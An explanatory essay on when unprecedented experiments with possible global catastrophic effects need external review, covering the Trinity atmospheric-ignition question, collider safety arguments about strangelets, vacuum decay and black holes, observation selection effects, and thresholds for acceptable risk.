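# When unprecedented experiments should require external review: precautionary reasoning about unknown catastrophic risks

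## The kind of experiment at issue

Scientists occasionally propose a new kind of experiment that might, in the worst case, irreversibly harm people who had no part in it. People have raised this worry about nuclear explosions, particle colliders, the alteration of dangerous viruses and, more recently, the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. Those who know the subject best usually think the chance of disaster is tiny, and they are often the ones who want to run the experiment. Deciding whether anybody else should have to examine the safety argument first involves physics, probability theory, law and political philosophy.

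### The atmosphere question at Los Alamos

In 1942 about eight physicists met at Berkeley to discuss atomic bombs. One of them, Edward Teller, hoped to use the heat of a fission bomb to set off fusion in a vessel of heavy hydrogen, and he asked whether the same heat might set off fusion in the air. Two nitrogen nuclei that collide hard enough can form other nuclei and release energy. If that energy heated the neighbouring air enough to repeat the process, the reaction would spread around the planet. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, takes this to be the first catastrophe of this kind that anyone seriously considered.

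Robert Oppenheimer, who soon became head of the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, took the question to his superior, Arthur Compton. Meanwhile Hans Bethe, later the laboratory's chief theorist, did a calculation and found ignition "incredibly unlikely", as he recalled in a 1991 interview published in Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*. Compton remembered that he and Oppenheimer had wanted more experiments to settle the matter. According to *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024), nobody had measured the relevant reaction rates by July 1945, when the laboratory exploded the first bomb in the Trinity test.

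The fullest calculation is in a classified report of August 1946, a year after the test, by Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller. At each temperature, they compared the rate at which nitrogen fusion produces energy with the rate at which electrons in the hot gas lose it by giving off X-rays, which escape because air is transparent to them. Burning can spread only if production exceeds loss. They had no measured value for how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so they assumed a high one. They treated nearly every collision between two nuclei as a reaction, and in a second version reduced the figure at low energies, where electrical repulsion keeps nuclei apart. The ratio of loss to production, which they called the "safety factor", shrank as the temperature rose but never fell below one. They added that bombs then under consideration could not reach the temperatures at which the margin was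 thin. In a larger fireball, electrons would also lose energy to the light they collided with, which would widen the margin again.

According to Kent, they allowed for a remote chance that burning might spread in a more complicated way than they had modelled, and they called further work highly desirable because the argument was complex and had no satisfactory experimental basis. They gave no probability of catastrophe, and Kent finds nothing in their results from which to derive one.

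Later work supported them. Bethe (1946), writing for the public a few months before the classified report, estimated the temperature of the air around an exploding bomb at about a million degrees, compared with twenty million at the centre of an ordinary star. He judged existing bombs safe "by enormous margins" but thought a new study essential before any test of an improved design. In the early 1950s, physicists at Oak Ridge National Laboratory measured the fusion rates with an accelerator built for the purpose and found them lower than had been assumed in 1946. In 1975, at the government's request, the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory ran the problem on modern computers. *LLL Comments on the Ultimate Catastrophe* (Batzel, 1975), written by the laboratory's director, describes a simulated explosion of 375 megatons with the nitrogen reaction rate set far above any plausible value. The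 reactions died out after adding less than 2.5 percent to the energy of the bomb.

The best-known number in the story is much less well sourced. In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck published a conversation with Compton in a Sunday supplement. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reprints part of it. By her account, Compton would have stopped the project if the calculated chance of destroying the Earth had been above "approximately three in one million", but it was slightly lower and the work continued. Bethe rejected this in 1976: "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible."

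It is unclear whether Compton ever gave the figure. Bethe offered conflicting explanations. In 1976 he wrote that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton; in 2000, in a message to Kent through an intermediary, he suggested that Compton had made the number up "off the top of his head". Kent thinks Compton probably did say it, since he never corrected such a damaging report. But his silence is weak evidence, because a Sunday supplement is easy to leave unanswered. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* casts more doubt on Buck's account, since many of her quotations repeat Compton's 1956 memoir almost word for word. Either way, the number does not come from the calculation, which by Bethe's account Compton had never seen.

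If Buck reported him correctly, one senior official of the project decided how much risk of extinction was acceptable for the whole world. Otherwise, these accounts give no evidence that anyone set a limit.

### Four features

The Trinity test had four features that seldom occur together, and it is the combination that makes the case for review worth arguing about.

The Trinity test had no precedent. Nobody had heated air in that way, so nobody could count past failures. But precedent is a matter of degree. Bethe could point to stars, which contain the same elements at higher temperatures, just as later physicists would point to cosmic rays to defend colliders. He conceded that the comparison was only supporting evidence, because knowledge of the temperatures inside stars rests on theory. A precedent also becomes less relevant as experiments grow. Trinity released the energy of about 20 kilotons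 of TNT, and the hydrogen bombs of the following decade released up to a thousand times more. Wiescher and Langanke report that the fear of ignition persisted throughout the testing programme.

The possible harm, a burning atmosphere, would have been completely irreversible and could have killed everyone. Some harms are irreversible but limited in scale, such as the loss of a single beetle species. Others, such as a financial crash, may have no obvious limit but still allow recovery.

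The harm would also have fallen on people outside the project. Unlike a test pilot, who accepts a danger in exchange for something and can refuse it, people in Brazil or Bengal in 1945 had not agreed to the risk and, because the project was secret, could not have objected to it.

Finally, the physicists could avoid the hazard entirely by not exploding the bomb, an option that does not exist for natural hazards such as asteroids. Someone is responsible for an experiment and plans when to run it, so that person can be required to meet a condition before it starts. Forgoing an experiment may still require a large sacrifice. The Americans believed they were racing Germany, and giving up the bomb might have meant losing the war. One team's restraint may also remove little of the danger if a rival runs the same experiment the following year.

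Most hazardous activities lack at least one of these features. The first trial of a new drug is unprecedented and avoidable, but any harm is normally limited to volunteers. Motor traffic kills bystanders, but we can estimate how many from a century of statistics.

### Why compensation and trial and error fail

The law often lets people do dangerous things and makes them pay if something goes wrong. The English case *Rylands v. Fletcher* (1868) set the pattern by making landowners liable, even if they were careful, when something dangerous they store escapes and damages a neighbour's property. The prospect of paying encourages people to take care, and the payment makes up for some of the damage.

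Neither effect holds at the scale of Trinity. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (Johnson, 2016) discusses "catastrophic and irreversible ultrahazards", in which a small trigger releases a very large force. Johnson includes events well short of the end of the world, such as a spacecraft carrying plutonium breaking up in the atmosphere. He argues that everyone bears the risk of such hazards, because no award of damages could make the defendant bear the loss. A company or laboratory can lose at most what it owns, so it has no more financial reason to avoid a disaster a thousand times larger than its assets than one that merely bankrupts it. In the worst case, no claimant or court would remain. Johnson adds that when the disaster is very improbable, the prospect of paying for it hardly influences anyone's conduct in advance. Legal restraint therefore has to come before the event, and he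 points to two established forms, court injunctions and agency regulation.

Trial and error fails for a related reason. When a boiler bursts, engineers find the weak seam and build the next boiler differently. This works because the error is survivable and its cause comes to light before too many more boilers go into service. The legal scholars Clayton Gillette and James Krier, whom Johnson cites, observe that irreversibility and latency (a long delay between cause and harm) "practically deny us the fruits of trial-and-error". Experimenters can still test the parts separately. Researchers used the Oak Ridge accelerator to test the dangerous reaction on a few nuclei at a time, without a bomb. Compton and Oppenheimer had wanted this experiment, but it took place several years after the explosion whose safety it would have helped to establish.

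### What it means not to know

People use "risk" loosely for any danger, but in the narrower sense it means a situation where the possible outcomes and their probabilities are both known. A motor insurer with a million customers, for example, knows fairly well how many of them will crash next year, though not which ones.

Under *uncertainty*, the possible outcomes are known but their probabilities are not. *Toward a Commonly Shared Public Policy Perspective for Analyzing Risk Coping Strategies* recounts how the economist Frank Knight made this distinction in 1921, separating what people can measure from what they can only judge. The physicists of 1942 faced uncertainty before they had done any calculations, because they could describe a burning atmosphere but could not assign it a probability.

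Under *ignorance*, some of the possible outcomes are also unknown. These are unknown unknowns. *Back to WHAT?*, an article on research ethics in the Covid-19 pandemic, uses the same threefold division. The environmental research institute IIED gives the example of "mad cow disease". Until scientists recognised that it could pass to people, nobody expected the human illness, so nobody could have estimated its probability. The European Environment Agency reviewed a series of environmental and health hazards and found that every activity behind them had undergone some kind of risk assessment, but the assessors had neglected the near certainty that their assessments would leave something out.

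The 1946 calculation also has a harmless gap. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller did not consider that neutrons from a bomb turn some nitrogen into radioactive carbon, as cosmic rays do naturally. Wiescher and Langanke note that weapons tests had doubled the proportion of this carbon in the atmosphere by the 1960s. This reaction had no bearing on ignition, the only question the three men were trying to answer.

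Even when someone offers a number for the risk, it may be an *estimate* of the probability or only a *risk bound*, which is an upper limit on it. Suppose a thousand lorries have crossed a new bridge and it still stands. If the chance of collapse were more than about 3 in 1,000 per lorry, a thousand safe crossings in a row would have had less than a 5 percent chance of happening, so 3 in 1,000 is a reasonable upper limit. The true figure might be one in a billion, or zero, and we can't tell which from the thousand crossings. Kent advises anyone who has only a bound to ask whether they would go ahead if the true probability were equal to it. That is a harsh test for a bridge that is probably fine, but it keeps people from being more reassured than the bound justifies.

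*Expected deaths* are the probability of a catastrophe multiplied by the number of people it would kill. In Johnson's example, a 1 in 10,000 chance of a million deaths gives 100 expected deaths. Compton's supposed limit of three in a million, applied to a world population of roughly 2.3 billion in 1945, gives about 7,000, although the actual outcome would have been either no deaths or everyone's. Expected deaths let us compare a remote catastrophe with ordinary dangers, but the figure is only as good as the probability used to calculate it. An upper bound on the probability gives an upper bound on expected deaths. Under uncertainty there is no agreed probability to multiply, and under ignorance some of the possible catastrophes are left out as well.

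### Four arrangements for review

Somebody has to judge such evidence before *operation*, the step at which the hazard could first arise. Arrangements for this differ in who the reviewers are, who picks them, and whether they have *approval power*, the authority to stop or delay operation.

| Arrangement | Who examines the safety argument | Who picks them | Approval power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-assessment | The project's own staff or superiors | The project | Only the project's own |
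| Panel chosen by the project | Experts from inside or outside | The project | None |
| Independent advice | People who neither run the project nor depend on it | Not the project alone | None; they advise or publish |
| Independent approval | People who neither run the project nor depend on it | Not the project alone | Yes |

Only independent advice and independent approval count as *external review*. The assessment at Los Alamos was internal throughout, since even Compton, to whom Oppenheimer took the problem, was a leader of the same programme. Johnson finds that American government agencies still largely judge the risks of their own experiments, although a private firm doing something dangerous may face a regulator that steps in at a one-in-a-million chance of killing a single person. Kent objects that a collider's managers choose the scientists on its safety panel, who then apply their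 own private sense of what risk is tolerable. He would include experts with no stake in the experiment in the debate and set the acceptable limit well beforehand. The Livermore study of 1975 is harder to classify. A government agency asked for it and a different laboratory did the work, but that laboratory designed nuclear weapons, so the study was not external review either.

The insiders at Los Alamos got the science right, and it was an outsider, a professor of radiation physics named Horace Dudley, who got it wrong when he reopened the question in 1975. An outside panel in 1945 would have struggled to find members, because so many of the people able to check Bethe's work were already building the bomb. But the physicists had no special authority on how large a chance of ending human life would be worth taking, or on who was entitled to take it, because those questions could not be answered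 with nuclear physics.

Stricter arrangements take time and money, and sometimes prevent the experiment, so not every novel project can warrant independent approval. The question is which of the four features justify which arrangement, and before which step. The step is clear for a bomb (detonation), a collider (the first collisions) and an engineered virus (its creation). An AI model could first become dangerous during training, during use inside the company that built it, or on release, and a review timed for release would be too late if the danger arose earlier.

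## What nature's own experiments can show

Bethe defended the bomb partly by pointing to the stars. Particle physicists make a similar case for colliders, machines that drive two beams of particles into each other at nearly the speed of light. Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, have been hitting the Earth, the Moon and the stars for billions of years, and some carry far more energy than any collider can supply. If such collisions could start a disaster, one should have happened by now. This is a *natural-experiment argument*, an argument that an experiment is safe because nature has done the same thing many times without disaster. Its strength depends on whether nature really has done the same thing and whether anyone would be alive to notice if it had gone wrong.

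### Three feared outcomes

*Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008) compares the energy of a proton collision in the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), at the CERN laboratory near Geneva, to that of two mosquitoes colliding. But the protons concentrate this energy in a space smaller than an atomic nucleus, and physicists have examined three ways this might cause a catastrophe.

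The most far-reaching proposed catastrophe is *vacuum decay*. Empty space can in principle exist in several states, and ours may not be the one with the lowest energy. Very pure water can stay liquid below its freezing point until a disturbance makes it freeze all at once. Similarly, a violent enough collision might create a small bubble of lower-energy vacuum, which would expand at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached.

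The second fear concerns *strangelets*, small lumps of "strange matter". Ordinary nuclei consist of two kinds of quark, up and down. A third kind, the strange quark, is heavier, but identical quarks cannot share a quantum state, so a mixture of three kinds may pack together with less energy than a mixture of two. In 1984 the physicist Edward Witten suggested that strange matter might be more stable than ordinary nuclei. A positively charged strangelet would gather electrons and sit in the wall of the machine like an exotic atom. A negatively charged strangelet would attract a nucleus, absorb it, capture electrons until its charge was negative again, and repeat the process. Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999) calculate in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?* that this could turn the Earth into a ball about 100 metres in radius.

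The remaining fear is that a collider could make a black hole that settles inside the Earth and swallows it. Under Einstein's theory of gravity, no collider could make a black hole, but it might be possible if space has extra dimensions.

### Counting collisions

In 1983, the astronomers Piet Hut and Martin Rees worked out the cosmic-ray argument for vacuum decay. They had in mind the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), then a proposed machine that would collide gold nuclei at Brookhaven National Laboratory near New York. They estimated that about 10⁴⁷ (a 1 followed by 47 zeros) comparable collisions had occurred close enough for the effects to have reached us by now. RHIC's planned total was 2 × 10¹¹.

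If each collision had a chance much above 1 in 10⁴⁷ of starting vacuum decay, at least one of the 10⁴⁷ past cosmic-ray collisions would probably have done so. For iron nuclei, the chance that RHIC's whole programme would start vacuum decay is therefore below about 2 × 10⁻³⁶. In *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, Jaffe, Busza and colleagues repeated the calculation for gold, which is about 100,000 times rarer than iron in cosmic rays. Both nuclei in a collision have to be heavy, so the factor of 100,000 applies twice and raises the limit to 2 × 10⁻²⁶.

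Ellis and colleagues estimate that about 10¹⁷ proton collisions should occur in each of the LHC's two main detectors over the life of the experiments. By their count, more than 3 × 10²² cosmic rays of at least the equivalent energy have struck the Earth since it formed, which amounts to about a hundred thousand LHC programmes. The equivalent figure is about a billion programmes for the Sun and about 10³¹ for the visible universe.

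But when a cosmic ray hits a stationary nucleus, the products fly onward at close to the speed of light. In a collider, the products can be almost at rest if the two beams meet head-on with equal momentum, because the momenta cancel.

The difference in speed does not matter for vacuum decay, since the bubble expands at the speed of light in any case. It matters a great deal for strangelets, which would be about as fragile as nuclei. Dar and colleagues estimate that a strangelet moving at less than a tenth of the speed of light has a fair chance of surviving a collision with a nucleus. A slow strangelet from RHIC could therefore come to rest intact in a magnet or a concrete wall, while a fast one from a cosmic-ray collision would very probably break up on the first nucleus it hit. A fast black hole would not break up, but if it had no electric charge it would pass straight through the Earth.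 The Earth could therefore have survived any number of fast strangelets or black holes and still be vulnerable to a slow one.

### The Moon as a detector

Public alarm about RHIC began in the summer of 1999 with letters in *Scientific American*. *The Black Hole Case* (2009) recounts that the physicist Frank Wilczek, replying to a reader, dismissed the concern about black holes but brought up strangelets, adding that a disaster was "not plausible". Within weeks, Brookhaven's director asked four physicists, including Wilczek, for a safety report. Their report was the first version of Jaffe and colleagues' review.

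They used the Moon because it has no atmosphere and its soil is rich in iron. On a planet with air, most cosmic rays hit light nuclei, and those collisions are unlikely to make strange matter. The researchers calculated that about 10²⁸ iron-on-iron collisions had taken place on the Moon at the energy of the AGS, an older and weaker Brookhaven machine. They based this on the measured flux of iron nuclei, the Moon's size and age, and the proportion of iron atoms in its soil.

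Next they estimated how many strangelets would have slowed down without breaking up. They assumed collisions produce strangelets at a range of speeds, so a few are nearly at rest relative to the Moon. They tried four versions of this assumption. In the least favourable, a strangelet made on the Moon was roughly a million times less likely to survive than one made at RHIC, which reduces the 10²⁸ collisions to the equivalent of 10²². Since the Moon has not turned into strange matter, the chance per collision must be below about 10⁻²². Multiplying by RHIC's 2 × 10¹¹ collisions gives a limit of 2 × 10⁻¹¹, or 1 in 50 billion, for the whole ten-year programme.

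The result depends heavily on which natural collisions count as similar to RHIC's. In the table, "gold" includes all nuclei with more than 70 protons.

| Collisions taken as a fair model of RHIC | Number on the Moon so far | Upper limit on the chance of catastrophe in ten years of RHIC |
|---|---|---|
| Iron on iron, at AGS energy | 10²⁸ | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| "Gold" on iron, at AGS energy | 10²³ | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
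| Iron on iron, at RHIC energy | 2 × 10²² | 10⁻⁵ |
| "Gold" on iron, at RHIC energy | 2 × 10¹⁷ | 1 (no limit) |

Jaffe and colleagues gave the top row the most weight, because they thought iron was heavy enough and strangelets were more likely to form at lower energies. Kent (2000), in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, objected that RHIC collides gold with gold, and that if only such collisions make dangerous strangelets, the Moon's survival sets no limit. Dar and colleagues found another gap, which affects every row. If strangelets form only at rest relative to the centre of the collision, all those made on the Moon would have been moving too fast to survive. Jaffe and colleagues called that assumption "bizarre" and knew of no physical reason for it. But if it were true, RHIC would be the first machine able to make strangelets nearly at rest in the laboratory.

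### Exploding stars

To close this gap, Dar and colleagues looked for a natural equivalent of a collider. Two cosmic rays of nearly equal energy occasionally collide head-on in space, and whatever they produce moves slowly. Space is so large and old that many such collisions have probably happened.

They counted only collisions between very heavy nuclei at RHIC's energy or above. If *p* is the chance that one such collision makes a slow strangelet, then over ten billion years these collisions would have left about 10⁻⁴¹ × *p* strangelets in each cubic centimetre of the galaxy. A star like the Sun forms from roughly 10⁵⁷ cubic centimetres of thin gas and would sweep up the strangelets with it, so its chance of containing one is about 10¹⁶ × *p*.

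A strangelet in a star would convert the star and release about a hundred times as much energy as a supernova releases as motion and light. Astronomers see fewer than about five supernovae per thousand years in a typical galaxy, and Dar and colleagues assumed that they would notice if strangelets raised that rate by half, adding about 2.5 per thousand years. A typical galaxy has some 25 billion stars, which averages 2.5 stars a year over ten billion years, so no more than about one star in a thousand can have been destroyed this way. Setting 10¹⁶ × *p* below 1 in 1,000 gives *p* below 10⁻¹⁹. For the ten-year programme, the limit is 2 × 10⁻⁸, or 1 in 50 million.

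They also considered stars that burn up slowly rather than explode. Too many such stars would outshine the rest of the galaxy, which gives the same limit, or one a hundred times weaker under the most pessimistic assumption about how long the burning takes.

Dar and colleagues concluded from the main limit that RHIC could safely run for 500 million years. Kent pointed out that this is a mistake. A limit of 2 × 10⁻⁹ per year adds up to 1 over 500 million years, so it is compatible with near-certain destruction within that period.

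The supernova limit also has gaps. Jaffe and colleagues noted that a strangelet might be unstable but last longer than a ten-millionth of a second. If made at RHIC, it would have time to stop in matter and start growing, whereas one made in space would decay harmlessly during the millions of years before a star formed around it. Kent added that the limit depends on the cube of the speed below which strangelets survive collisions. If the true speed is half of what Dar and colleagues assumed, the limit is eight times weaker. He also suggested that strangelets might turn into something harmless when they absorb hydrogen, which fills interstellar space, but not when they absorb the heavier nuclei in a laboratory.

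The supernova limit does not cover short-lived strangelets, but the lunar limit does, because a strangelet created on the Moon would have matter around it immediately. Strangelets that form only at rest fall outside the lunar limit but are covered by the supernova one. A dangerous strangelet would therefore need at least two unusual properties to escape both limits. Jaffe and colleagues nevertheless conceded that observation alone gives no fully satisfactory limit if one makes the worst assumption at every step.

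Their confidence rested mainly on theory. A catastrophe requires that strange matter be stable in bulk, that small lumps of it last long enough, that they carry a negative charge, and that collisions can make them. They thought each of these unlikely, and compared the last to producing an ice cube in a furnace, because the collisions are far too hot for anything so loosely bound to survive. Data from the AGS suggested that each extra proton or neutron in a clump makes it about fifty times rarer, and they assumed a further factor of five for each strange quark. A typical dangerous strangelet, as heavy as 20 protons and containing 22 strange quarks, would then appear about once in 10⁴⁶ collisions. They also pointed out that a gap in the astronomical limits does not make a dangerous strangelet more likely. Kent objected that nobody had shown the assumptions behind the published limits to be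 nearly as certain as the limits implied, but he did not challenge the theoretical arguments.

The supernova method also weakens as colliders improve, because cosmic rays are rarer at higher energies. For the lead collisions planned at the LHC, about thirty times more energetic than RHIC's, Dar and colleagues calculated that the safety margin would shrink by a factor of about 50,000, turning 1 in 50 million into roughly 1 in 1,000. They advised finding better arguments. Running RHIC provided some of the best evidence about the LHC. Ellis and colleagues report that by 2008 RHIC's measurements fitted a simple model in which particles form as if from a hot gas, and on that model the LHC would make strangelets even more rarely than RHIC.

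### The black-hole argument changes

The reasoning about black holes changed several times in a decade. In their review of RHIC, Jaffe and colleagues calculated that gravity in its collisions would be at least 10²² times too weak to form a black hole. They called accelerators that came remotely close to the required strength "a pipe dream" for the foreseeable future.

In 2001 two teams of theorists showed otherwise. Gravity may seem weak only because it spreads into extra dimensions that we don't notice. If so, it could be much stronger at very short distances, and the LHC might reach the energy at which black holes form, around one teraelectronvolt (TeV). Giddings and Thomas wrote in *High Energy Colliders as Black Hole Factories* that the LHC would then produce them in large numbers. Landsberg put the rate at about one a second in *Discovering New Physics in the Decays of Black Holes*.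 They saw this as an opportunity for research, because they expected the black holes to evaporate almost instantly by *Hawking radiation*, a process predicted by Stephen Hawking in which black holes emit particles and lose mass.

CERN's next safety report, in 2003, relied on this evaporation, according to the chronology in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). A year later, Unruh and Schützhold pointed out in *On the Universality of the Hawking Effect* that the standard derivation of Hawking's result involves waves so short that the known equations probably fail for them. They identified general conditions under which the result still holds, but also found plausible-looking cases in which it does not. They concluded that whether real black holes evaporate "remains an open question".

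CERN set up a new safety group in 2007. Much of the group's case on black holes rests on *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, in which Giddings and Mangano (2008) considered what would happen if the black holes did not evaporate. They thought the black holes would evaporate. Physicists had by then derived evaporation in several independent ways, and quantum theory implies that anything made from colliding quarks can decay back into ordinary particles.

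They first considered black holes that carry an electric charge. Most would have one at first, because the colliding quarks are charged. Matter slows any charged particle in a well-understood way. The Earth would stop charged black holes with masses up to about 7 TeV, and the Sun would stop ones far heavier than the 14 TeV the LHC could make. Cosmic rays would have left many such black holes in the Sun, and the Sun has survived.

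Black holes that lost their charge are harder to rule out. The process that would neutralise them resembles Hawking radiation, and Giddings and Mangano knew of no consistent theory in which one happens without the other, but they could not strictly exclude such a theory. A fast neutral hole would pass through the Earth and the Sun, so their survival doesn't show that a slow one from the LHC, which might stay in the Earth, would be harmless.

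They therefore calculated how quickly a trapped hole could grow, assuming the fastest growth wherever a step was uncertain. The time depends on the number of dimensions, including time. In the standard versions of the theory with eight or more dimensions, growth would take around 100 billion years, much longer than the Sun will last. With seven, it would take at least 6 billion years. But with six, the hole could consume the Earth within tens of thousands of years, and with five it could also be quick.

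For the dangerous cases, they turned to white dwarfs, burnt-out stars dense enough to stop even a fast neutral hole. Here they assumed the slowest growth, so that any errors in the two calculations would both be on the side of caution. If there were five or six dimensions, cosmic rays would have destroyed a white dwarf of the Sun's mass within thousands of years, but astronomers know of white dwarfs more than a billion years old. For some versions of the theory, both arguments rule out danger. Neutron stars, which are denser still, provide another, less certain check, because it depends on what the most energetic cosmic rays are made of.

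Giddings and Mangano found "no risk of any significance whatsoever". The astrophysicist Rainer Plaga disputed this, and *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* notes that they answered only some of his points. It also suggests that repeated confident conclusions, each with new reasons, could be a sign that the researchers were working towards a fixed result. That is possible, but the 2008 argument is also better than its predecessors, because its conclusion holds even if the critics' main premise is true. It would survive a flaw in Hawking's theory that would have undone the 2003 argument.

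*Black holes, TeV-scale gravity and the LHC* (2013) reported that the LHC had so far shown no sign of black holes. A more powerful machine would need a new calculation. Sokolov and Pshirkov did one for a proposed 100 TeV collider in *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production* (2016). They recalculated which numbers of dimensions would be dangerous and what could be inferred from white dwarfs and neutron stars, and they excluded stable charged black holes.

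### What survivors can infer

Hut and Rees's argument about vacuum decay has a different weakness. They reasoned from our existence that no bubble has reached us, but if one had, nobody would be here to observe it. This is an *observation selection effect*, a bias that arises because only survivors can make the observation. A mountaineer who has climbed a peak twenty times can't judge its danger from that record alone, because only climbers who survived can look back on their records.

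In *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) argued that the Earth's survival so far is biased evidence of safety. Even if vacuum decay typically sterilised a region of space every 10,000 years, any observers would find themselves in a region that had so far escaped. Tegmark and Bostrom instead used the date of the Earth's formation, which is free of this bias.

Suppose catastrophes strike any given place at random, once every τ years on average. The chance that a place escapes for a time *t* is then e^(−*t*/τ). For observers to exist, their place must escape catastrophe for a time *t*ₚ, from the Big Bang until their planet forms, and then for a further time *t*ₒ while they evolve. The chance of both is e^(−*t*ₚ/τ) × e^(−*t*ₒ/τ). Nobody knows how long observers usually take to evolve, but if that time doesn't depend on when the planet formed, the second factor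 is the same for early and late planets and drops out of the comparison. The number of observers on planets formed at a given date is then proportional to the rate at which habitable planets were forming at that date, multiplied by e^(−*t*ₚ/τ).

When τ is short, this factor removes nearly all the late planets, so almost every observer should live on an early one. The Earth formed late, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. Using a published estimate of planet formation, Tegmark and Bostrom found that if τ were below 1.1 billion years, fewer than one observer in a thousand would live on a planet that formed so late. They concluded, with 99.9 percent confidence, that such catastrophes happen at most about once per billion years. They then used the Brookhaven report's claim that nature produces the relevant collisions at least a thousand times as often as accelerators do. Dividing one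 in a billion by a thousand, they limited the risk from accelerators to one in a trillion (10⁻¹²) per year.

Kent replied in *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date* that the factor e^(−*t*ₚ/τ) is unjustified for most of the catastrophes in question. It would be right only if they could ruin a planet's prospects before the planet existed, at the same rate since the Big Bang. An asteroid cannot hit a planet that has not formed, and a black hole or strangelet that arrived early would probably not still be there when the planet formed. Without the factor, early and late planets face the same danger while observers evolve, so we cannot infer anything about τ from the Earth's formation date.

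Kent also rejected the step from one in a billion to one in a trillion. He noted that, under sufficiently cautious assumptions, Jaffe and colleagues' evidence shows only that accelerators are ten times less dangerous than nature, not a thousand times. Nobody had shown that the probability of those assumptions being right was much smaller than one in a trillion.

Kent is right about black holes and strangelets, so the limit of 10⁻¹² a year fails as a general result. But his objection does not apply to vacuum decay, the case for which Tegmark and Bostrom most needed the argument. A bubble that passed through our region before the Earth formed would have prevented it from forming, so the factor applies in this case. If at most one bubble per billion years would have reached us, then at most about a dozen would have done so since the Big Bang, whereas Hut and Rees had allowed for about one. The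 correction therefore weakens their limit only about tenfold, from near 10⁻²⁶ to near 10⁻²⁵, which is still extremely small.

Tegmark and Bostrom also give evidence on the other two scenarios that does not depend on the disputed factor. None of the planets from Mercury to Neptune has collapsed into a black hole or a ball of strange matter in 4.6 billion years. Some planets around other stars still block part of their star's light as they pass in front of it, which a collapsed planet would be too small to do. Many stars are more than ten billion years old. If any of these planets or stars had been destroyed, we would have lived to see it, unless its destruction had also destroyed us. The white dwarfs and supernovae are evidence of the same kind. The Moon is more doubtful evidence, because Dar and colleagues thought that a planet turning into strange matter might explode like a supernova, and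 people on Earth would hardly have survived such an explosion so nearby.

### The condition for using nature as evidence

An argument from natural experiments works only if relevantly similar events have happened in nature, often, and where we could see the result. For vacuum decay, the difficulty is seeing the result. For strangelets, it is similarity, since natural collisions may involve different nuclei from those in a collider or produce strangelets at a different speed. For neutral black holes, natural collisions with white dwarfs are similar enough, but those with the Earth and the Sun are not. Frequency becomes a problem for all three risks as colliders reach higher energies.

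Scientists can measure how often a natural event occurs, but they need theory to judge how closely it resembles an experiment. As Kent observed, no limit on the risk follows from data alone, and anyone who quotes one must be at least as sure of the theory linking the natural event to the experiment. White dwarfs are good evidence about the LHC only because physicists understand how dense matter slows a moving object and how a black hole draws in matter from a distance, neither of which depends on what happens inside the hole.

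## How small a probability would be acceptable

Even a sound limit on a risk has to be compared with an acceptable level of risk. Dar and colleagues put the chance that ten years of running RHIC would destroy the Earth below 2 × 10⁻⁸, or 1 in 50 million, and called this limit "safe and stringent". They did not say what limit would have been too weak. Kent found hardly any serious discussion of the question, so he tried to answer it from how people treat other dangers.

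He set aside the theoretical arguments against strangelets and asked only whether the limits drawn from the Moon and the stars were reassuring by themselves. Several physicists had written as if they were. If they were right, nobody would need to decide how far to trust the theory.

### A hundred and twenty deaths

About six billion people were alive when RHIC started. Multiplying that number by 2 × 10⁻⁸ gives 120 expected deaths. Kent asks whether the American government would have approved the collider if it had been certain to kill 120 members of the public, for example through a radiation hazard. He is sure it would not, and guesses that most people would set the limit at about ten deaths or fewer.

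If the collider were to kill 120 people picked at random from the whole world, we would object to the deaths, even though each person's risk would be only 1 in 50 million, about an American's chance of being killed by a shark in a given year. A 1 in 50 million chance that the collider kills everyone would give each person the same risk. It differs only in that the deaths would all come together instead of being scattered.

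Kent argues that the gamble is at least as bad as the 120 certain deaths, although some people might prefer it because it would almost certainly kill nobody. His reason is that people are normally *risk averse*, meaning they would rather accept a moderate loss than a gamble with the same average loss and a small chance of ruin. This is why householders buy fire insurance even though the insurer expects to profit from them. He also assumes that a disaster killing a million people is at least a million times as bad as one death. Together these assumptions imply that the gamble is at least as bad as its expected number of deaths, but Kent does not say how much worse we should consider it. Someone neutral about risk would treat the two cases as equal, and 120 deaths would still be too many.

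His first threshold assumes that one certain death is not negligible. A risk to six billion people is then negligible only if its probability is well below 1 in 6 billion, or about 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰. This limit applies to the whole experiment and includes only people now alive. An *acceptable* risk could be larger than a negligible one. If people would tolerate ten deaths for the sake of the physics, the limit rises to about 1.7 × 10⁻⁹, which is still one-twelfth of the limit Dar and colleagues offered.

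### A limit borrowed from nuclear waste

Kent takes his second threshold from British rules on burying solid nuclear waste. The National Radiological Protection Board set a limit for the people a site would endanger most, usually a group of between a few and a few hundred. Their risk of serious harm had to stay below 1 in 100,000 a year, and the operator had to keep looking for improvements until the risk fell below 1 in a million. The board set a separate limit of 1 in a million a year for unlikely natural events that could cause severe radiation injuries.

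Kent supposes that such an event would kill about five people. A 1 in a million chance a year of five deaths is 5 × 10⁻⁶ expected deaths a year. To keep expected deaths at that level with six billion lives at stake, the probability of catastrophe must be at most about 10⁻¹⁵ a year, and risk aversion would lower that limit further. Spread over ten years, the limit from Dar and colleagues is 2 × 10⁻⁹ a year, two million times higher.

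The figure of 10⁻¹⁵ depends on the rule chosen. With 300 people at risk instead of five, it becomes 5 × 10⁻¹⁴. Regulators also accept more danger when the benefits are large. Johnson cites a case in which the American Nuclear Regulatory Commission, given the value of nuclear power, considered an added cancer risk of 1.3 in 10,000 from reactor accidents. Using that risk in Kent's calculation, again with five people, gives an acceptable probability of roughly 10⁻¹³ a year, and the RHIC limit would still be about 20,000 times too high.

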